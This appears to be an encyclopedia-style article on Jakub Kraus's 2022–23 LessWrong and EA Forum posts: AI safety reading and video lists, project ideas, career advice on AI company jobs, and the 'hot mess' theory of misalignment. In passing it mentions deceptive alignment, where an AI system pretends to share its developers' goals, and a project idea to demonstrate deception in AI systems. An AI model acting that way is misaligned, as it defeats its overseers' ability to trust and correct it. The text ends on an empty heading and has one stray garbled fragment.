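# Jakub Kraus's LessWrong and EA Forum posts on AI safety resources and field-building

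## Kraus, the Michigan student group and the posts

Jakub Kraus is a writer and editor who works on artificial intelligence (AI). Between August 2022 and May 2023, first as an undergraduate at the University of Michigan and then as a recent graduate, he posted about AI safety on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, under the username JakubK. AI safety is work to reduce harm from AI, and Kraus was mostly concerned with catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The field includes AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and AI governance, which deals with laws, company rules and international agreements. Most of the posts collect introductions, videos and project ideas for newcomers and for students who run AI safety clubs. A few argue a point or recommend a book.

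Kraus graduated in December 2022 with majors in mathematics and data science. *Risks from advanced AI*, his 299-slide deck, lists his activities around that time. He ran the Michigan AI Safety Initiative (MAISI), a student group, and led discussions for two online courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals and Intro to ML Safety. He also researched and wrote scripts for Rob Miles's YouTube channel, which explains AI safety, and helped with some governance research. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that has since shut down, later employed him as Technical Content Lead, according to its staff page, *Jakub Kraus*. He is now an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, after a fellowship writing about AI at the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare, according to his Lawfare author page, *Jakub Kraus*.

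### The forums and the course

LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already writing about the dangers of advanced AI, and the subject has taken up much of the site ever since. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them think reducing risks from AI is one of the best ways to do that. Anyone can post on either site, and authors often post the same text on both. Readers vote posts up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, partly determines how prominently a post appears.

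Many of the people Kraus wrote for had entered AI safety through AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. Richard Ngo, who by 2022 worked on AI governance at OpenAI, put together the first curriculum in January 2021. Each week for a semester, participants did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. They started with the basics of machine learning and the argument that AGI could threaten humanity's survival. They then studied research topics such as reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what it should aim for, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. The course also covered careers.

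EA Cambridge, a group in England, ran the course online. A student organiser elsewhere could run a local version without designing a syllabus, using an application form, a message to the computer science mailing list and a ready-made guide for facilitators. Participants did not need a background in computer science. An organiser without time to run a local version could instead spend perhaps a couple of hours advertising the Cambridge one.

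### Why student groups were spreading

On 30 June 2022, an organiser made the case for university groups on the EA Forum. The organiser started from the premise that AI might pose an existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) within decades, or at least this century, and argued that far too few researchers, engineers, policy specialists and operations staff were working on the problem. Many university students had not yet settled on a career, and most, including those already interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. The organiser also thought talent mattered a great deal because a small number of machine learning researchers produce a very large share of influential work, so reaching one such person early could justify a lot of a group's spending on things like pizza.

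More than 80 universities had an effective altruism group, but the organiser knew of only 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, and nine that had run the AGISF alignment course in the previous semester. By November the estimate had risen to about 30. The organiser also favoured a separate club for AI safety, because the average computer science student wouldn't associate the phrase "effective altruism" with AI or computing.

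There were risks, and the organiser named two. A badly run group could leave students with a poor impression of the field. Or it could succeed in getting them excited about AGI and send them into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. The suggested publicity has a cost of its own, I̶t̶ 

since the organiser advised leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of it to appear more mainstream, and students who sign up on those terms learn only later what the course is mainly about.

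The evidence for all this was thin. It came from several groups' experience over a single semester, with no comparison between students who took part and similar students who did not. Students who volunteer to spend a semester reading about AI risk might have found the field anyway. This kind of evidence is still missing. In a September 2026 post listed in the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* index, Laura Thomas-Walters asks whether AI safety talent programmes work and answers in the title that "nobody has run the study that would tell us."

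The growth of student groups is easier to document. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard students started a group in spring 2022 that a year later had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship programme with roughly 50 other students. Kairos, an organisation that supports such groups, put their number at about 50 worldwide in March 2025 and described a network of nearly 100 that October, supported by more than $1.4 million in grants. Both counts come from job advertisements, and Kairos may include groups that would not have met the 2022 standard of "significant" activity, so the rise from 16 is only a rough measure.

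In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, closed its own programme for university groups and handed responsibility for funding most AI safety groups to Kairos. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Covarrubias (2026) announced two years of funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, for all of Kairos's work.

### MAISI

Michigan was not on the June 2022 list. Kraus ran the technical alignment track of AGISF there that autumn, and by early 2023 he was presenting MAISI on the forums as a new group. MAISI says on its EA Forum page that it focuses on preventing catastrophes. It aims to build a community at the university, launch students into AI safety careers and do its own research.

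*Get Involved*, an undated page on MAISI's website, lists an introductory course, hackathons, social events and career advice. Members can also join a project with the Michigan Data Science Team that applies interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, to healthcare data. The project gives students practice in a technique that safety researchers use, though it has little to do with extinction risk.

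### The posts

Kraus's posts grew out of this work. For example, the guide for students who had finished a first course started as a handout for his own AGISF participants. The table gives the posts in order, with approximate dates for those from 2023.

| Date | Post | EA Forum karma, where shown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2022 | Question: does China have AI alignment resources or institutions, and how can people prioritise creating more? | 18 |
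| 13 December 2022 | Question: what are the best introductory overviews of AGI safety? | 21 |
| By January 2023 | List of AI safety videos and podcasts | – |
| By January 2023 | Short introduction to AI risk from the MAISI website | 8 |
| January 2023 | List of AI safety project ideas | – |
| Early 2023 | Guide for students who had finished a first course | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and Gary Marcus's problems | – |
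| Spring 2023 | Notes on the "hot mess" theory | 44 |
| May 2023 | Cass Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* | – |

These scores are modest compared with those of two other EA Forum posts, the announcement of Harvard's group (128 points) and an April 2023 map of AI safety organisations (194). But karma is a poor guide to how much a reference list is used, since readers can bookmark it and return to it for months without voting.

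In the highest-scoring post shown, Kraus argues with someone. In three of the 2023 posts, he argues with someone or at least discusses a single idea, rather than listing resources.

Kraus's *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) responds to repeated criticism of language models by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Marcus had published simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and then did the same for its successor, GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander reproduced many of them in *My Bet*, an Astral Codex Ten post arguing that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Kraus gave GPT-4 the questions from Alexander's post, asking for answers of 50 words or less, and judged every answer correct, including those to 15 problems that GPT-3 had got wrong. He then challenged Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and would mostly still work on GPT-5.

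Commenters objected that the questions were famous and almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. One reader rephrased a couple of them and reported that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the questions had been published with GPT-3's bad answers, so training on them would not obviously teach a model the good ones. Neither reply settles the matter, and a handful of prompts cannot show that a class of problems has become easy. But the pattern Kraus described did continue. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) describes a similar exercise with OpenAI's later model o1, which avoided the mistakes Marcus had just found in an older model.

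The "hot mess" post is the most substantial of the three. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was challenging a familiar story in which a superintelligent system pursues one wrong goal with complete consistency, which is less likely if intelligence brings inconsistency. To test the idea, he asked 14 friends with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning for help. Some listed 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models, then five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Entries ranked as smarter tended to rank as less coherent, strongly so among living creatures and AI models and moderately among institutions.

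Kraus (2023), in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, called the survey a cool idea but its result weak evidence, because the sample was small, the six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, and the trend might not hold for systems far more intelligent than anything on the list. His main objection, which would apply even if the survey were perfect, was that a system needs to be only somewhat coherent to be dangerous. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organisations, but Kraus thought that if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still go after the resources and influence that help with nearly any goal.

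Kraus also encouraged Sohl-Dickstein to look for an objective measure of coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein later worked on one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, split the errors of AI models into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. If its wrong answers scatter evenly around the right one, all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The researchers measured incoherence in models from 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were equally coherent or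 less so.

This replaces the opinions of six raters with a measurement, which answers one of Kraus's complaints. It also supports his doubt that the original trend was dependable, since "smarter means messier" held only in some settings. It does not address his point about Congress, because the measure works only where there is a defined right answer and cannot show how much damage a powerful but inconsistent system would do.

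Kraus's *Averting Catastrophe* (2023) mainly points readers to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2021 book of the same name. Kraus found the book while researching the precautionary principle, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have mentioned it on the EA Forum. Sunstein asks how governments should act under "Knightian uncertainty", when they cannot put probabilities on the possible outcomes. He answers that they may sometimes need the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government that followed it would accept a moderate but certain loss to rule out a disaster of unknown likelihood. Kraus did not work through what that would mean for AI, but he picked out two of Sunstein's papers as especially relevant to existential risk, "Irreversible and Catastrophic" and "The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle".

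## Advice for students who had finished a first course

Students who finished AGISF knew the main arguments about AI risk but often had no obvious next step. *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF* explains that a few programmes could turn graduates of the course into researchers or engineers but had too few mentors for everyone, so many people would have to study more independently. Kraus tried to help with his Michigan handout, and he posted a public version on both forums in January 2023. One reader thanked him and commented that participants had been asking for more concrete things to do during or after the course.

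### Advice, projects and study

Kraus first told students to get feedback on their plans. He encouraged them to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers AI one of the world's most pressing problems. He noted that its advisers knew a lot about AI safety, though they weren't AI researchers. The charity AI Safety Support offered career coaching as an alternative. He also pointed students to a careers document by Richard Ngo and to the AGISF Opportunities Board for jobs and internships. Students who wanted to try academic research could apply for a stipend for experimental work on making machine learning safer.

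Kraus next suggested personal projects. He quoted the writer Scott Young on retrieval practice, which means closing the book and trying to recall what was in it. Young says this worked better than fancier study methods in trials that compared them directly. Kraus also linked his separate list of exercises and projects, and suggested working with a friend. Young's evidence is about memory, so it supports exercises on the course material more than it supports starting a research project.

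Kraus recommended Justin Johnson's Michigan class on deep learning for computer vision, the best course he had taken in electrical engineering and computer science, to students who needed more technical skill. He also recommended some online courses and said that studying outside university is sometimes a quicker way to learn advanced material.

But he didn't want students to put off projects until they had learned everything. He described two extremes: learning all the background before doing anything, or starting immediately and picking it up as needed. He suggested something in between and told students to experiment. Kraus linked to a post on common traps for new researchers, co-written by Akash Wasil, that is more definite about how much to learn first. It advises them to get the basics, then learn things as they come up in the work, but warns that people can overcorrect and never learn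 the maths or computer science they need.

The guide then covers newsletters, videos and forum posts. Kraus listed several research digests, from occasional newsletters to a daily feed of machine learning papers, most of them having little to do with safety. His LessWrong selection included Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances. Kraus put two responses next to it so students could see that experts disagreed. One was from DeepMind's alignment team, and the other was from a writer who agreed with only part of the post.

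### Jobs that shorten the time to prepare

Before listing organisations, Kraus warned students that some jobs could make things worse. He thought humanity could use a lot more time to prepare for advanced AI, so he opposed most work that would significantly reduce that time, including some work at top AI companies. Even a job that contributes to safety can have this effect, so he told students to consider what a particular role would do rather than apply for every job with "AI safety" in the description. He also pointed out that some safety research isn't very useful, even if the researchers mean well.

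80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that has arguably sped up AI development as a whole. In this technique, people judge a model's answers and developers use the judgements to train it, which makes the model easier to control but also more useful. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

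Kraus applied his argument to three companies. OpenAI and DeepMind were leading the development of more capable AI. He opposed some of that work but recommended their jobs in alignment, safety and governance. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company, but some of its projects, such as the Claude chatbot, seemed to Kraus to be accelerating progress towards advanced AI, so he gave no blanket recommendation for roles there.

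He favoured some jobs and not others at all three, though this may sound harsher on Anthropic. A student might assume that every job at Anthropic is a safety job because it is a "safety company".

In the career slides of his *Risks from advanced AI* deck, Kraus told his audience that some of the options weren't helpful, some might be harmful, and it was hard to tell which. He offered no test for telling good jobs from harmful ones. The slides, many of which quote other writers, cover more kinds of work than the guide does. They include government policy, forecasting, journalism, computer hardware, the everyday running of organisations, and information security, since someone could steal a powerful AI system. For non-technical jobs at AI companies, the slide includes a warning that they "can easily do more harm than good!"

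The deck also lists types of work that have little guidance available, such as developing safety standards or educating key people at AI companies. For undergraduates, Kraus recommended networking, internships, university groups, learning crucial skills efficiently and following the news.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks it would be a mistake for people worried about AI to avoid the leading companies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away, progress would slow slightly because fewer people would work on capabilities. But many of the remaining developers don't want to slow down, and they would take the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky would prefer slower progress, all else equal, but he thought this outcome would be bad on net. In his view, a leading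 company can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder and its president.

Kraus and Karnofsky both value extra time, but they disagree about how much of it people gain by turning down jobs and what people give up by doing so. Kraus already recommended safety roles at OpenAI and DeepMind, so they disagree mostly about non-safety jobs at such companies.

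Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written when he was about to start work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but argues that many proposals for restraint are meant to buy time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that learning. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if it weren't, he could see a case for working there, provided his own role did more good than harm. Kraus judged jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind in a similar way. Carlsmith also accepts that he is adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, and that his pay and shares could distort his judgement.

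Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, is stricter than Kraus. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), he advises against working at the leading labs at all. He argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A researcher's contract might also forbid sharing an important discovery outside the company.

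80,000 Hours surveyed people it considers experts and reached a position fairly close to Kraus's. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress, and its rule of thumb, with some exceptions, is to avoid work where that is a primary effect. But it also raises a problem for Kraus's premise. If computing power keeps growing while AI research slows, progress could be faster later, when the systems are more dangerous. A delay now might leave less time when people need it most.

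### Wasil's list

Akash Wasil published another guide for newcomers, *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (2022), three months before Kraus's. The two are easy to confuse because both collect resources for people starting out, and they cover some of the same ground. LessWrong's list of posts from 28 October 2022 gives the author's username as Akash, while another copy of the list shows it as Orpheus16. According to the EA Forum version, the post had 70 karma and nine comments on LessWrong.

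Wasil called AGISF a decent place to start but worried that a popular curriculum could get everyone thinking in the same ways. This would be especially bad if researchers were already coming up with the same ideas. Wasil advised finishing the course in one to four weeks instead of eight, to leave time to think and write. Wasil then suggested doing at least one or two weeks of research without much contact with others, so that students could form some opinions before hearing what established researchers thought. After that, Wasil recommended finding people to argue with.

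The post gives exercises for working alone. A newcomer could write down naive ideas for solving alignment, or read someone else's post and mark which arguments seem right. Another exercise is to avoid words such as "AGI" and "reward" and see how that changes one's thinking.

Neither Wasil nor Kraus had data comparing ways to learn. *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF* ranks working in person with a mentor first and working alone last by a wide margin, but this is also one person's impression, and the writer hadn't taken the main mentored programmes. Working alone for a week or two would waste little time even if that ranking is right, but six months would be a bigger risk.

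### One student with both guides

Imagine a Michigan student who finishes AGISF in December 2022. She knows calculus and linear algebra but has never taken a machine learning class.

A student who has finished a first course can start with Wasil's list. It is too late for her to rush through AGISF, but she can spend two weeks of the winter break writing down how she would solve alignment and which of Yudkowsky's "lethalities" she finds convincing, then show her notes to another student in January. Wasil gives three ways to continue: independent research, a programme in the AI safety community, or something outside it, such as a degree or an internship. She could also consider ML Safety Scholars, a programme for beginners in machine learning, and spend an hour or two applying to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to study. Wasil thought more people should apply to this fund, even if they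 were unsure about it.

If she followed Kraus's guide, she would talk to someone sooner. She would request a call with 80,000 Hours and sign up for Johnson's class when it is next available. In the meantime, she would start a small project with a friend and look up the machine learning she needs as she goes. Later, she might see an opening for an engineer to improve a chatbot at a company known for its safety work. Kraus's warning, which Wasil's list lacks, would give her a reason to ask whether the job would make AI safer or help the company build more powerful systems.

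She can easily use both guides. They conflict mainly over the first few weeks, and this matters only if Wasil is right that talking to people early makes newcomers less original.

### The human side of alignment

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, commented on Wasil's post that advice for newcomers focused heavily on AI and neglected human values, even though behavioural and social scientists had studied them for decades. He wanted such advice to include work on human psychology and suggested several books, including Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* and Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*.

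One reader replied that researchers were nowhere near aligning AI with human values and were still trying to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. Miller answered that if the field was that far behind, it made no sense to advocate further AI research. He also thought researchers couldn't say what deceptive alignment was without a fairly detailed account of real alignment. Another reader agreed with Miller and wondered whether it was possible to formalise morality. The last person to reply said that getting AI to learn human values is extremely hard and conceded that capabilities would need to slow down, but wasn't hopeful.

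Miller's complaint describes the readings fairly. Wasil included a fellowship for philosophers and another, PIBBSS, for social and natural scientists, but no introduction to research on what people value. Kraus's guide has much the same gap. Carlsmith has since gone to Anthropic to work on part of Miller's side of the problem, helping decide what character and values Claude should have. He takes seriously an objection much like the first reader's, that the greater danger comes from AI systems that ignore their instructions, however well written. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because a system that follows badly chosen instructions could also cause a catastrophe.

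### What still exists in 2026

By February 2023, four months after posting the list, Wasil had marked the Refine research programme as no longer running and pointed readers interested in Remix, an interpretability programme, to an internship instead. Much of what the two guides recommended has changed since then.

Courses from BlueDot Impact have replaced AGISF. In early 2026, BlueDot offered one each on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Student groups can use the materials without permission if they credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. MIT AI Alignment still uses the older format. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group, twice as long as Wasil's upper limit, although members have no work between meetings.

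Kraus suggested 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Support for individual advice. 80,000 Hours is still active. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, its co-founder Benjamin Todd discussed a new book of career advice for a time of rapid AI progress. AI Safety Support shut down in July 2023, according to the EA Forum's entry on *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*.

The person running the charity said in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that it was closing because of burnout and lack of money. It had run out of funding while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which Wasil had encouraged newcomers to try. The fund was also short of money. A donor who could have paid for a year of the charity's work held back, assuming that the fund hadn't replied because it had concerns. One commenter hoped that AI Safety Quest, a volunteer effort, would take over several of the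 charity's main duties.

Arkose, which later offered calls to mid-career machine learning professionals, also closed for lack of funding. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. They had to judge what they would have done without the call, but their answers suggest that a service could be popular with its users and still fail to find funders.

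MATS, a mentoring programme that both Kraus and Wasil listed, planned to take 120 fellows for 12 weeks in summer 2026. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Kraus also listed, were advertising fellowships or courses for 2026. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of his suggestions, closed in April 2024.

Students looking for a first project now have an option much like the one Kraus's commenter wanted. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026* describes a five-week course in which participants work with an AI safety expert and publish a write-up. BlueDot Impact also offers small grants for these projects. By 2026 it had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that amount.

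## The lists of introductions, videos and projects, and who used them

Kraus kept his lists of introductions, videos and projects in Google documents, so he could add good suggestions without rewriting his posts. He announced each list on the forums and asked readers what was missing.

This made updating easy but left two versions in circulation. For example, the forum post about projects contains a copy of the document as it stood on 19 January 2023. In March, Kraus reorganised the document and added governance projects, but he only put a one-line notice about this at the top of the post, so readers who didn't open the document missed the new projects.

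### Introductions for the public and for researchers

Kraus wrote *Best introductory overviews of AGI safety* in December 2022 as a question to other forum users. He listed as many good overviews of AI risk as he could find, and hoped readers would say which were better and which worked best for which kinds of people.

Kraus listed 17 entries for a popular audience, including a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk and a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky. He also included Wikipedia's article on AI alignment, which he called "perhaps the most important to get right!" The group for AI researchers is much shorter and includes Dan Hendrycks's "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and an essay by Sam Bowman urging people who study language models to engage with safety concerns. Kraus also listed podcasts, talks and surveys of the alignment field.

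Some of the "popular" readings are demanding. Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk is in the same group as the Vox article, and Kraus didn't indicate how long or difficult anything was.

Readers suggested other introductions. One LessWrong user's favourite for AI researchers was an essay by Ajeya Cotra, because it describes a specific way of training a system that could lead to deceptive alignment. Kraus had forgotten to include it. Another user proposed Tim Urban's two-part introduction on the blog Wait But Why, along with a reply by Luke Muehlhauser. Someone answered that Urban's was perhaps the most enjoyable to read but that sceptics might not take it seriously.

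On the EA Forum, a reader reported some success with the sections on AI in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Both sections are under ten pages, and several people had clearly reviewed them. The reader advised lending someone the book and pointing out the best part, but not buying them a copy, because that might make the giver look obsessed.

The EA Forum answers also include a small test. Someone showed a newcomer a document with the top 10% of the short arguments for AI safety from a competition. It didn't work very well, and the tester suspected that the arguments looked good mainly to people who already knew the concepts. The test involved only one newcomer, but most of the other recommendations came with no test.

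One commenter had written an introduction for colleagues at Meta. The commenter said that this internal note had received over 300 reactions and that people had got in touch to say it had convinced them to switch to alignment work. Kraus added it to his document. The messages are better evidence of persuasion than the reactions, since people can react to a note without agreeing with it, but the commenter didn't say how many people had written or whether they changed jobs. These readers had also found the note before Kraus listed it, so their responses are little evidence of his list's influence.

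### Whether "AGI Ruin" suits beginners

Kraus's popular group included Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", published in June 2022. An EA Forum reader objected that the post was for people who already knew the subject. The second item on Yudkowsky's list goes straight into a detailed description of AI killing everyone with nanobots. The reader acknowledged that Yudkowsky was making a narrower point about the gap between human intelligence and the best possible AGI, but still thought the post was a poor place to start.

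The reader preferred Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". It had more than 600 citations, but it was a bit long and several sections were badly out of date.

Kraus mostly agreed about "AGI Ruin" but called it "an excellent intro for particular types of people". He had included it after hearing Shoshannah Tekofsky say on a podcast with Akash Wasil that the post was Tekofsky's first serious encounter with arguments about AI risk.

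Tekofsky's experience shows that the post can work as an introduction, but not how often it does, because people who stopped reading at the part about nanobots are unlikely to discuss it on an AI safety podcast. If the post suits only certain readers, Kraus could have said so in the list. His guide for course graduates, a month later, was a better place for the post, since those students knew the basics and he gave them two responses to read alongside it.

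In the same EA Forum discussion, a reader suggested a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for sceptical AI scientists. The reader thought a real debate was bound to be balanced. But both men consider AI a serious danger and disagree mainly about how events will unfold, so a scientist who doubts the danger would find neither of them defending that view.

### Videos for group meetings

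Kraus made his video list mainly for people who run AI safety groups. He tried to include every active YouTube channel with videos that seemed worth sharing in such a group, and added some podcasts. He sorted suggested videos into categories such as career planning, rationality, individual researchers and agent foundations (theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions).

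The document also had tips for running video discussions and questions to ask afterwards. These would have saved an organiser more work than the video links, which anyone could find on YouTube with some patience. But the document had very few questions in January 2023, and Kraus planned to write more for MAISI over the next few months.

A LessWrong user offered an older list that included a few channels Kraus had missed, such as Mutual Information. Kraus, commenting as JakubK on someone else's list, suggested a section for similar resources and gave the site aisafety.video as an example.

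### Exercises and projects

*List of technical AI safety exercises and projects* (Kraus, 2023) lists about two dozen practical things to do, which vary a lot in difficulty. A beginner could summarise a reading or try the ten exercises from Wasil's list. Someone who can program could implement an important paper in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The most ambitious entries are research questions, including Neel Nanda's 200 open problems in interpretability.

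Kraus also listed competitions and hackathons, with instructions for hosting a hackathon at a university. He highly recommended "Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering", a guide with resources for people at different skill levels. His own list isn't sorted by skill level, and many entries appear under the name of the researcher or organisation that proposed them, which helps only readers who already know who Evan Hubinger or Buck Shlegeris is.

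A LessWrong user linked to a wish-list of bigger projects, and Kraus added it. He was then asked to put his document, "with a question-shaped title", in the Google Drive folder of AISafety.info, a volunteer-run question-and-answer site started by YouTuber Rob Miles's team. Kraus agreed and called the document "What are some exercises and projects I can try?"

### What reached AISafety.info

AISafety.info works much like Kraus's lists did. Each answer has its own Google document, which readers can open from the site to leave comments.

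An October 2024 development copy of the site includes the page *What are some exercises and projects I can try?*. The page still has about 20 of Kraus's original entries, several with his notes word for word. For instance, it still includes the advice to message a researcher called Thomas Larsen if you are interested in demonstrating deception in AI systems. The table compares this copy with the list in Kraus's forum post.

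| | Forum copy, January 2023 | AISafety.info copy, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | One list, partly grouped by person or organisation | Technical projects, governance projects, and projects that cover both |
| Governance | No separate section | Research ideas from GovAI, questions about computing power, and projects from a governance course |
| Technical additions | – | Research directions from an OpenAI grant programme, open problems on brain-like AGI, and software projects for students |
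| AI Alignment Awards | Listed as an option | Marked as a contest that ended in May 2023 |
| General advice | Suggest additions to the document | Join an online AI safety community and ask for feedback or ideas |

Kraus's March 2023 edit may have started the governance section. It is unclear who made the later changes. The new order is better because a student interested in policy no longer has to read through the technical projects.

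That student could still end up on the wrong page, because the development copy also has *What are some AI governance exercises and projects I can try?*. This page repeats most of Kraus's entries, although its introduction describes a focus on policy. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, supplied one of the few entries that fit that focus. Most of the others are technical, including the suggestion to implement a deep reinforcement learning paper.

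Someone probably also copied from Kraus's list of introductions for AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety*, but without a credit or an edit history the connection is unconfirmed. The page has many of the same readings, and its line about audio recordings is almost identical to his, with the same seven sources in the same order. It also includes several things his commenters suggested, such as the AI section of *The Precipice*, the results of the arguments competition, and Urban's articles with Muehlhauser's reply.

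The AISafety.info page is easier for a beginner to use than Kraus's list. It starts with six recommendations and their reading times, from about ten minutes to about six hours. Two of the six were on Kraus's list: Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims" and the 80,000 Hours profile. The page sorts most of the other readings by length, warns that some of them are more than five years old, and links to arguments that AI safety might be less important. "AGI Ruin" appears further down, with a response by Christiano.

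There is less evidence about who used the video list. AISafety.info's answer about videos has a Google document called *Where can I find videos about AI safety?*, a question in the site's usual style. The document has no visible credits or history, so a connection to Kraus's document is also unconfirmed.

At least one person working in the field has used the video answer. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025) calls it "a great resource", but Chana Messinger, who works on 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel AI in Context, was looking for a newer kind of video, with more urgency and higher production values. Messinger therefore listed people and organisations that make videos, including filmmakers, TikTok creators and producers who might want to get involved. A club organiser choosing a video to show has different needs, so Messinger's comment isn't much of a criticism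 of the older list.

### Karma, comments and reuse

Of the lists, the projects list has the clearest history of reuse. The post had 15 karma and no comments on the EA Forum, but the request from AISafety.info came on LessWrong.

Karma also doesn't count people who opened the Google document through a link from a friend or a group organiser. Comments are more informative because they show what readers changed. However, most commenters knew the field well enough to suggest additions, and the lists were largely for people who didn't.

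Reuse is stronger evidence that a list was useful. Someone connected with AISafety.info wanted Kraus's document, and much of it was still on the site's development copy 21 months later. This doesn't show that any student chose a project from the document, finished the project or learned anything.

Reuse can also keep old advice in circulation. In July 2024, Nanda wrote in a note added to the 200 open problems that they were fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, they didn't cover sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The AISafety.info copy from October 2024 still listed the problems without a warning.

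### The lists that do this job now

Kraus stopped updating one of his lists because he thought a collection of syllabi from EA Eindhoven, a Dutch student group, was more comprehensive. AISafety.com, a separate site from AISafety.info, now relies partly on paid work to keep its lists current. Bryce Robertson, one of its organisers, wrote that useful resources for the field generally become outdated, and that the team used to make changes only when it heard about them but now also checks on a schedule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the site about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and other costs.

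The nearest replacement for Kraus's introductions and videos is the site's *Media channels* page, last updated on 11 March 2026. It briefly describes books, articles, newsletters, podcasts and YouTube channels. According to *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, which announced the page, readers can filter it by format, and organisers can send it to people who ask for recommendations. The page still lists Urban's articles and *The Precipice*. It also includes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that the site describes as a primer. This gives organisers an alternative to "AGI Ruin" and a 2008 paper when they want to introduce a beginner to Yudkowsky's case.

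Anyone who finds that page too long could try 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025). It is the kind of selection Kraus had asked his readers to help with. 80,000 Hours chose the readings for their influence and doesn't agree with everything in them. They include *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly, and Ege Erdil's argument that transformative AI is still decades away.

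A newer LessWrong post collects lists of project ideas and usually leaves out anything from before 2024. One list has more than 100 suggestions for evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave, and another has 78 ideas for research on AI governance. For people who would rather help an existing project, AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* gives a contact for each one and shows whether it is active or needs someone to take it over. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* has separate advice for student groups and for people who already have careers.

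None of these lists shows which research questions people have already made progress on. In *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* (2026), Lloyd proposed a regularly updated database that would do this. The closest thing Lloyd could find was a list of lists from EA Midwest. Lloyd thought AI could do most of the collecting and sorting, but worried that the database might also help people working against the AI safety community.

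## Explaining AI risk and running meetings

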